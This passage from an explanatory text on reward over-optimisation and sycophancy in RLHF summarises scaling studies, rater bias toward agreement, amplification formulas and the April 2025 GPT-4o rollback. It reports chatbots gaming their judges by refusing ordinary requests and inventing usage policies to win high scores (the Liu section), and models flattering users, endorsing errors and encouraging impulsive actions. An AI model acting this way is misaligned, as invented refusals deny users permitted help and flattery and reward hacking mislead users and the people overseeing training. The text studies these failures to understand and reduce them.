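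Skalse and colleagues (2022) called a proxy "unhackable" if developers can optimise it as hard as they like without doing harm. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that they found this condition extremely restrictive, because any non-trivial unhackable proxy must rank all possible models in the same order as the true reward does. No reward model trained on a sample of ratings will do that, but an imperfect one can still be good enough if selection stays within the range where its ranking is mostly right.

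### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues measured how far selection could go before quality fell. Human ratings would have cost too much, because tracing a curve means measuring small differences at many points. Instead, they used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

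The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, following one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: gold gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(a − b·ln d)

Here d is again √KL, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Roughly, a describes how much selection helps at first and b how quickly that benefit shrinks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

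Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. (A caption in the paper mislabels a/2b as the maximum score.) The gain falls back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·ln d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and its height is b·e^(a/b − 1). The gain falls back to zero at e times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

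With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best of 10 replies gains 0.90, the best of 100 gains 1.18, the best of 1,000 gains 1.25, and the best of 60,000 gains 1.16. The curve is so flat near its peak that developers could pass the peak without noticing. In reinforcement learning, the peak is sensitive to b because its formula has b in an exponent. If a = 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

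Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the chatbot could move further before its quality fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger chatbot started from a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to replies unlike any that the proxy had learned from. They also found that reinforcement learning reaches the same proxy score at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n, so the same divergence does not mean the same amount of selection under the two methods.

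One of their examples used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small proxy with 12 million parameters. Among 10 candidates, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 and had a gold score of 0.48. Among 30, it was a remark about stirring liquids, which scored 0.65 but had a gold score of −0.15. Among 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 but had a gold score of −0.34. Results vary a good deal from question to question, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

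The same pattern appears with newer models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a far more capable gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, to train smaller judges. When those judges scored replies without reasoning first, the chatbots' training scores rose but their gold scores eventually fell.

A reward model's accuracy on ordinary replies is also a poor guide to how well it withstands selection. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models with judges that either reasoned first or gave an immediate verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched set-ups, the model trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak score from the gold judge. The judges' training also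 differed, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. In a separate comparison, a reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better story-writing model than a later version that was 82.3% accurate.

High gold ratings did not guarantee variety either. In one set-up, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version opened with the same line. Raychev and colleagues had the gold judge compare stories one pair at a time, so it could not penalise repetition that appears only across many stories. A chatbot's users would notice such repetition after a few conversations.

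### How much more preference data can help

Gao and colleagues saw that extra comparisons helped but found no clean rule for how much. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed one. Their theory starts from a large collection of possible replies, whose qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each reply is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Developers have M comparisons, and they allow the chatbot a KL divergence of at most K from the reference model. However cleverly they use the data, their average gain in quality is at most

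σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The formula combines two ceilings, and the lower one applies. One limits how much a chatbot's average quality can rise when its KL divergence from the reference model is K. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity f under the new model is at most K plus ln(average of e^f under the reference model). Let f be t times the difference between a reply's quality and the reference model's average, where t is any positive number. If quality under the reference model is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the logarithm equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is lowest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

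The number of comparisons sets the other ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Because the replies' qualities are independent, the data contain no information about any other reply, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Developers can therefore do no better than pick the best of the 2pM relevant replies they have compared. The expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln m), and the extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of falling back on an average reply.

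If every reply is relevant (p = 1) and K is large enough not to matter, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.90σ. A million comparisons raise that limit by only 38%, to 5.39σ. If only one reply in 1,000 is relevant, the same increase in data raises the limit from 1.48σ to 3.90σ. Extra data therefore helps most when little of the existing data is relevant to the prompt, as in unusual conversations.

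In many practical cases, K limits the gain before the amount of data does. Choosing the best of 1,000 replies gives a KL divergence of 5.9, which limits the gain to 3.44σ, slightly above the 3.24σ that a perfect judge achieves. Making full use of a million comparisons would require a K of 14.5, which best-of-n reaches only with about 5.4 million candidates. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with ln(pM). A smaller K wastes data, while a larger one risks over-optimisation.

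They also show that the ceiling is not far above what developers can achieve. Developers can pick about √(2M) replies, compare every pair, and choose the best relevant reply from the resulting ranking. For large M and K, this achieves at least about 1/√2 of the ceiling.

The bound levels off instead of falling like the curves of Gao and colleagues. In the theory, the proxy's score for each reply equals that reply's expected quality given the data, so a reply that nobody compared gets an average score. Optimising such a proxy cannot reduce expected quality. Real reward models give confident scores to unfamiliar replies, and optimisation can do damage there.

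Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. A chatbot wrote 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model judged them in 300,000 separate pairs. The researchers trained proxies of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then generated 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's highest average gold gain at any strength of selection. If the theory is right, this peak should rise linearly with √(ln M).

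The peaks followed √(ln M) closely. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the researchers added realistic noise, which reversed a third of the labels, √(ln M) explained between 94.7% and 96.3%, and ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. With noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √(ln M) over ln M for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. Ten values of M between 600 and 300,000 can hardly separate two such similar curves. Under either rule, each tenfold increase in data raises the peak by no more than the previous one did.

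Each line had two free constants, so the fit supports the shape of the rule but not its exact size. The data grew by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the result is more about the variety of prompts than about repeated judgements of the same situation.

### Where the assumptions fail

The qualities of different replies are not independent. If people prefer a calm tone to a breezy one in a few hundred comparisons, that is evidence about thousands of calm and breezy replies that nobody has rated. Reward models are useful because they generalise in this way. Developers might therefore get more from M comparisons than the data ceiling allows. The ceiling from K does not depend on independence between replies, so it still holds if quality is roughly normal.

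Similarity among the candidates can also reduce the gain. If 100 candidates are ten ideas, each phrased in ten nearly identical ways, the best is about as good as the best of ten, or 1.54 standard deviations above average instead of 2.51. Chatbots that open 94% of their stories with the same line may come close to this. Drawing more candidates from such a model adds few real alternatives.

The normal distribution is another idealisation. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, gold scores leaned towards the low side, with fewer outstanding replies than a bell curve would have. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the square-root rule with an exact one for training with a KL penalty. Since ideal training reweights replies by e^(score/λ), the score equals λ times the logarithm of the change in probability,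 plus a constant. Subtracting the average score under the old model from the average under the new one gives a gain of

λ × [KL(new ‖ reference) + KL(reference ‖ new)]

For normally distributed scores, this limit is σ√(2·KL), so the square-root rule is a special case. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the exact limit on safety and summarisation tasks. Best-of-n came close to it, while two common reinforcement-learning algorithms fell well short. That fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that reinforcement learning needs more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

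A more serious weakness is that all these experiments use a model in place of people. The gold model in the riddle example gave 0.48 to "A sponge" and 0.55 to a later answer that described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability", though few people would rank them that way. Raychev and colleagues built their gold judge from Reddit votes on stories, and it matched those votes 79% of the time. When they used a different model to compare the best writers from two of their set-ups, it rated the one trained by an immediate judge higher in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

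Liu and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem of falling gold scores, but reading the replies revealed that the chatbots had learned to fool the gold judge. A chatbot would refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declare the refusal appropriate. The gold judge rated this highly, even though its instructions included a rule against replies that try to win high scores by manipulation. The method also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged a public creative-writing benchmark where a small model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues had thought their models too weak to attempt such manipulation.

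Gold-model experiments probably understate the danger for a persona. They measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, and Gao and colleagues point out that there is a further gap between raters' choices and what people really want. The proxy and the gold model also often have similar designs or training, so they may share errors and both give high scores to replies that people would mark down. No one has traced the whole curve with human judges, so we don't know where the peak lies for a real persona.

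### What the usual safeguards gain

The measured benefit of a KL penalty is small or uncertain. Gao and colleagues found that it raised the proxy score at a given divergence but left the gold score unchanged. It affected gold quality only by stopping the chatbot from diverging further, much as ending training early would have. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues trained without the penalty because adding it had not improved their results.

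The penalty can even reduce quality. When Raychev and colleagues lowered λ from 0.1 to 0.002, the best gold rating in the run rose from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead usually means odds of ten to one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the penalty works "decently well". In its tests, a different technique, which discourages large gradients (the signals used to adjust the model's weights), usually did better, especially with weak reward models. These results are compatible if the penalty helps only in runs that would otherwise go past the peak. In shorter runs, or with a better reward model, it mostly limits improvement.

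Early stopping means keeping a version from before the decline. Raychev and colleagues report that, from its best point to the end of training, the average run lost 60 Elo with immediate judges and 130 with reasoning judges. On the usual scale, the best version would beat the last one in about 59% and 68% of comparisons, respectively. One run fell from 803 to 501, below the 542 that an untrained judge had achieved by the same step. These losses are an upper estimate of what early stopping could recover, because the researchers found each peak afterwards by looking through about 47 gold ratings. The highest of 47 noisy ratings is partly luck, for the same reason that the best reply's score is inflated.

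Developers who lack a gold judge have to guess when to stop training, and no fixed step suits every model. With reasoning judges, the largest of the story-writing models peaked around step 130 and a smaller one around step 320. One option is to train a reward model on each half of the human comparisons, then use one to train the chatbot and the other to check it. Lambert reproduces a 2022 result from Bai and colleagues in which the two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. Comparing the scores catches errors peculiar to one reward model but misses any bias shared by all the ratings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead stopped training when an automatic detector found signs of over-optimisation. On a model with seven billion parameters, and with GPT-4 as the judge, this beat both ordinary training and training with a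 KL penalty.

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, so a reply has to score well with most of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, though the title of the Eisenstein paper adds that they "do not eliminate" it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the shortfall from ideal training shrinks with the square root of the number of reward models, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many models.

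Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces only the errors they do not share. In the earlier example, where error is as variable as quality, using one reward model to choose from 100 replies gains 1.77. Averaging four with independent errors raises the gain to 2.24, and the maximum possible is 2.51. But reward models trained on the same ratings will all have learned to score longer replies, or replies that agree with the user, higher. If they share half the variance of their errors, averaging four gains 1.97, and adding more cannot raise the gain above 2.05.

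## How a slight preference for agreement becomes flattery

Many raters prefer replies that agree with the user, and because they share this preference, averaging their ratings doesn't remove it. Agreement is often right, but it becomes sycophancy when a chatbot endorses a false claim, backs a bad plan or praises weak work because the user seems to want it to.

### How much raters favour agreement

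Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. It predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

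With everything else equal, a single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Raters also gave some credit for truthfulness, but a false reply could still win if it agreed with the user and was good in other ways.

The researchers also tested replies to 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a reply that convincingly agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This was a severe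 test, because the researchers had selected each agreeing reply from 4,096 candidates for its high score. The crowdworkers could not look anything up and were not the people who held the false beliefs, so their choices show how well outsiders recognise a persuasive falsehood, not how much people enjoy hearing that they are right.

Sharma and colleagues' regression counted all agreement with the user, whether or not the user was right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They had a language model place each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judge separately whether the user's claim was valid. In two checks, the model matched human labels on 92% and 93% of items. They applied this method to HH-RLHF, to votes from Chatbot Arena,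 and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries designed to capture differences in values.

| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Preferred reply agreed less | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

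Excluding pairs in which both replies were equally agreeable, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52.5% in Community Alignment. These win rates correspond to leads of about 0.36 and 0.10 points on the Bradley-Terry scale.

Much of this lead was justified. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. In cases where agreement is a fault, shown in the last column of the table, the direction of the gap varies by dataset. The effect of higher stakes varies too. From low-consequence to high-consequence claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

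Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that raters generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. But they point out that even deserved agreement can mislead a reward model. If most users in a dataset are right, agreeing replies usually win, and the model may learn to reward agreement itself, and so reward it equally when the user is wrong. The researchers examined only the labels and trained no model on them, so they could not measure how often this happens.

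### From a slight lead to a common habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns such a lead into behaviour. They started from the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, which multiplies the old probability of each reply by e^(score/λ). Call this factor the reply's weight. Suppose a user makes an error, and a share p of the reference model's replies agree with it. After training, the share is

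p·W₁ / (p·W₁ + (1 − p)·W₀)

where W₁ is the average weight of the agreeing replies and W₀ is the average weight of the others. The share rises exactly when W₁ is larger than W₀, that is, when agreeing replies are over-represented among highly scored ones. The same holds for any other behaviour, such as joking or apologising. Optimisation makes it more common if it goes together with high weights in the reference model's replies, and less common if it goes together with low ones.

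In the simplest case, 20% of replies agree with the error before training, and agreeing adds a constant amount, the lead, to a reply's score. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 4, and training multiplies them by e^(lead/λ).

| Strength of optimisation (1/λ) | Share agreeing if agreement scores 0.1 higher | Share agreeing if agreement scores 0.5 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
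| 1 | 22% | 29% |
| 2 | 23% | 40% |
| 4 | 27% | 65% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% |

A lead of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time. This preference is mild, only slightly stronger than the 59% in two of the datasets above, but with 1/λ = 4 it turns an occasional fault into the usual response. With a lead of 0.1, raters choose the agreeing reply 52.5% of the time, and strong optimisation can still double the share of agreeing replies in the chatbot's output.

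Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes when the reference model is very likely to give the correct answer whatever the user thinks. With a starting share of 0.1% and a lead of 0.5, agreement reaches only 0.7% at 1/λ = 4. But this protection weakens as optimisation gets stronger, and at 1/λ = 10 the share is 13%.

Real scores vary within each group, so the group with the higher average score does not always become more common. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1. Of the corrections, 99% score 0, but 1% are so tactful and clear that they score 3. Agreeing replies have a much higher average. Starting from 20%, agreement rises to 36% at 1/λ = 1, but falls to 27% at 1/λ = 2 and below 1% at 1/λ = 4, where the few excellent corrections make up almost all replies. The opposite can happen if a few flattering replies score far above all the corrections. A developer who checks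 for sycophancy after a short training run therefore can't assume that a longer one will move the model in the same direction.

Best-of-n follows a similar rule, except that it depends only on how replies rank. If agreement always adds the same amount to the score and nothing else affects it, the size of that amount doesn't matter, and an agreeing reply is chosen whenever the candidates include one. If 20% of replies agree to begin with, that happens 59% of the time with four candidates and 97% of the time with sixteen. In practice other qualities also affect the ranking, so the rise is slower.

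### Where the lead in the score comes from

Under weak optimisation, the average lead does determine the direction. Shapira and colleagues traced that lead back to the ratings. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can create it. If the Bradley-Terry model describes raters exactly and the data are unlimited, the reward model's average lead for agreement equals the average log-odds with which agreeing replies win those comparisons. (The log-odds of a win rate q are ln(q/(1 − q)), which is the score difference that would produce it.)

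Agreeing replies can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average score. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 65% of the time, and the tenth endorses something so alarming that it loses 999 times in 1,000. Agreeing replies then win 58.5% of comparisons, but their average score is 0.13 points lower than that of the corrections, because the rare losses are so large. Strong dislike of the worst flattery can therefore outweigh a mild preference for the ordinary kind, at least until optimisation is strong enough for the highest scores to dominate.

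The preference also has no political direction. Raters may reward agreement both with a user who calls climate change a hoax and with one who exaggerates its effects. Including equal numbers of each case in the dataset would balance the opinions, but the reward model could still learn to favour whichever opinion the user has just expressed.

### Measurements of real reward models

To see how common the lead is, Shapira and colleagues used questions from tests of factual knowledge. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure". In others, the user asked whether the model was sure of its first answer. They collected 128 replies to each prompt, half from a model instructed to support the user and half from the same model instructed to be accurate. They scored the replies with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

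The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The correcting replies scored higher on the rest, so the reward models gave accuracy the higher score more often than not. The split was similar for all three models, although the largest had about seventeen times as many parameters as the smallest.

The figure is approximate. The instruction to support the user may also have made replies more encouraging or less hedged, and the reward models may have been scoring those qualities. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also contain no error, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

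They then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They sorted the prompts by the direction of the tilt and ran best-of-n on replies from a different model. Choosing from more candidates made agreement more frequent on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and rarer where it favoured correction. This was partly to be expected, because the same reward model had sorted the prompts and chosen the replies, but the test also showed that a tilt measured on one model's replies carries over to another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, though this comparison covers only one pair of models.

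A reward model can favour agreement on some prompts and penalise it on others, which helps to explain a mixed result from 2023. Sharma and colleagues tested whether optimising against Claude 2's reward model increases sycophancy, and found that the answer depended on the kind of sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the model became more inclined to praise arguments that users said they liked, and to go along with users who named the wrong author of a poem. But when the researchers used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the chosen replies became less likely to repeat the wrong author or to change an answer to suit the user. Both tests used the same reward model, but with different prompts and candidate replies. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must also have contributed.

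In the misconception experiment, selection reduced sycophancy, but much less than it could have. The researchers had a model write 4,096 replies under instructions to be sycophantic, then used the reward model to pick one. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred truthful replies would have lowered this to about 25%, because in the remaining cases none of the replies corrected the user.

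### People who rate replies to their own messages

Raters might reward agreement because it seems kind or supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. They might also hold the belief themselves and take a correction for a mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the preference for agreement should be strongest when the same person writes the message and rates the reply. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat will ask a question that assumes it, then mark down a reply that contradicts it. An independent rater has only an average chance of sharing the misconception.

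They did not test this, but figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues partly support it. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own questions, and their dataset showed the largest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, at 23.4 points. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply in such cases. Across all claims, however, HH-RLHF had a larger gap than Chatbot Arena, even though its crowdworkers were only asked to choose as if they had written the requests. The datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions, so a proper test would have two groups rate the same replies, one of them made up of the people who asked the questions.

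The answer matters for commercial chatbots because users who press the thumbs-up button are rating replies to their own messages. If the conjecture is right, the cheapest and most plentiful feedback a company has is also the most biased towards agreement.

### Penalising agreement

The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever a reply agrees with a user who is wrong. They ask for the smallest change to ordinary training that stops agreement from rising above its level in the reference model. Of all the models that meet this condition, exactly one is closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would have produced. Developers can reach it by setting the penalty to

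λ × ln(W₁/W₀)

or to zero if W₁ is no larger than W₀. In the simple case above, the ratio W₁/W₀ is e^(0.5/λ), so the penalty is 0.5. It cancels the lead exactly, and the share stays at 20% however strong the optimisation. The rest of the reward is untouched, so the model can still learn to be clear, funny or brief. Since a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, developers could use a single one for all such prompts, which would hold agreement steady on average but not on every prompt.

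The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy the reference model already has. It also depends on a detector that can recognise agreement. Users often imply their opinions through how they frame a question, and a reply can endorse an opinion by leaving out what counts against it. The training system must also identify when the user is wrong, or it will penalise the chatbot for agreeing with people who are right.

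Small failures of the detector can undo much of the benefit. Suppose the lead and the penalty are both 0.5, and the detector misses one agreeing reply in ten, perhaps because those replies agree in a guarded way. Agreement then rises from 20% to 29% at 1/λ = 4 and to 80% at 1/λ = 10. Nearly all of the increase comes from the guarded replies, because they escape the penalty that cancels the obvious ones' lead. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will be noisy and that optimisation may exploit its systematic errors.

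They did not test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. As they say, it isn't surprising that penalising a measured behaviour lowers the measurement. Nobody has yet shown that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one would.

Another option is to stop relying on human choices. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports feedback based on explicit rules or other models, which might not inherit raters' biases. But an AI judge can acquire the same preference from the wording of its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate" the user's views. The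 social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges that followed these rubrics, and separately with judges that followed the opposite of each. They measured how often each version agreed with test messages that called for some disagreement. After 10 training steps, the versions trained to show a value agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their opposites. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the versions trained to show a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and their opposites 36.9%. By then, the gap was in the same direction for all 20 values.

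The effect is modest, and the 20 values used were picked from 3,602 because they were likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the gap went in either direction. Still, the experiment shows a judge's preference growing into behaviour step by step, with no sign of levelling off when training stopped. It also suggests that reading the judge's rubric first is an easy precaution. Anyone who read the rubric for social harmony could have seen the problem, whereas a preference spread over thousands of human choices is much harder to spot.

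### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a released chatbot is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected this data for years, seemed not to have used it this way before.

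Before release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each candidate said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about changes in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec discourages it, but none of the evaluations required before launch measured it.

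The company relied on the favourable numbers despite a vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

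OpenAI explained the cause in two posts, the first more certain than the second. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the withdrawal, states that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer post that followed presents the sequence of events as fact: which signal the company added, what the tests showed, what the testers said and when each version went out. It offers its explanation of those events as an "early assessment". OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs data had likely amplified the shift, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this was generally so.

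Neither post reports an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs signal, or without any other single change. Such experiments would have shown how much each change contributed. The thumbs signal is therefore a plausible but unproven cause.

The explanation fits the arithmetic of amplification. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old mixture of signals scored agreeing with an error 0.2 points lower than correcting it, and that each of three changes raised the score for agreeing by 0.1. With 1/λ = 4 and a starting share of 20%, the old mixture would have reduced agreement to 10%. Any one of the changes would have given 14%, which is still an improvement on the reference model and might pass unnoticed. All three together turn the 0.2 penalty into a 0.1 bonus and raise agreement to 27%, a reversal that testing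 each change separately would miss.

The favourable A/B test is also easy to explain. OpenAI counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in such tests, among other signals, and it had just trained the candidate model partly on those ratings. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will flatter, and will then do well in a test that counts them. The expert testers were useful because they judged instead whether the replies matched OpenAI's written description of how the model should behave.

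In response, the company changed its launch rules to treat problems of personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) as possible reasons to block a launch, as it already did with other safety problems. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when the A/B results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

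In the first post, OpenAI also described two plans that concern the feedback itself. It said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several default personalities. Measuring long-term satisfaction should reveal flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret, but not flattery that they never regret or that changes what they want from a chatbot.

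### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When a user challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they weren't sure of it, an assistant's accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

Companies have since reported large reductions in sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, an online table of published results, lists offline test scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main model (64% lower) and 4 for its reasoning model (72% lower). Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists falls of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early A/B tests. According to the online fact-check *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored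 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1.

Anthropic reports that later Claude models continue the trend. Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Anthropic found this model less prone to sycophancy than its predecessors and rival models. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" replies. A chatbot that has learned not to flatter may discourage reasonable plans, and this would look like progress on a test that counts only inappropriate agreement.

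These figures come from different tests, mostly run by the companies that made the models, so they can't be joined into a single curve. At least one set of results points the other way. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* gives sycophancy rates of 53 for GPT-5.2, 68 for Gemini 3 Flash and 34 for the much older GPT-4o. With 100 test items, the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o is nearly three standard errors, too large to put down to chance, though it may depend on how this test defines sycophancy.

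The broadest comparison on a common scale is by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who tested 14 models released up to early 2026. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to check. The models agreed inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time, with an average of a little over 20%. Several Claude models were close to zero. Since the messages were built to cause trouble, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. But some developers have almost eliminated the behaviour on this test, so it can't be an unavoidable result of training on feedback.

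A chatbot that rarely agrees inappropriately with isolated messages may do so more often once it has information about the user. When the researchers put a paragraph describing the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of some other person made little difference, so the extra text alone was not the cause. When a long technical conversation separated the description from the message, the rate was only 2.4 points above the original. The users were invented, and real memory systems store patchier information. Still, the result bears on whether memory increases sycophancy in general or only in some cases, a question OpenAI had left open in 2025.

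The models also agreed inappropriately more often with users who were not open to disagreement. On average, the 14 models did so 34.2% of the time when a message showed that its writer was not open to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when it showed that the writer was.

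## How training one trait changes others

Training can spread habits that no developer asked for, such as sycophancy. Any feature that high-scoring replies share can become more common this way, including features nobody thought about.

Habits also spread from one situation to another. A chatbot uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding a certain manner in reply to one prompt can change its replies to others. This does not happen in the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, where each prompt is a separate problem.

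### The goblins in ChatGPT

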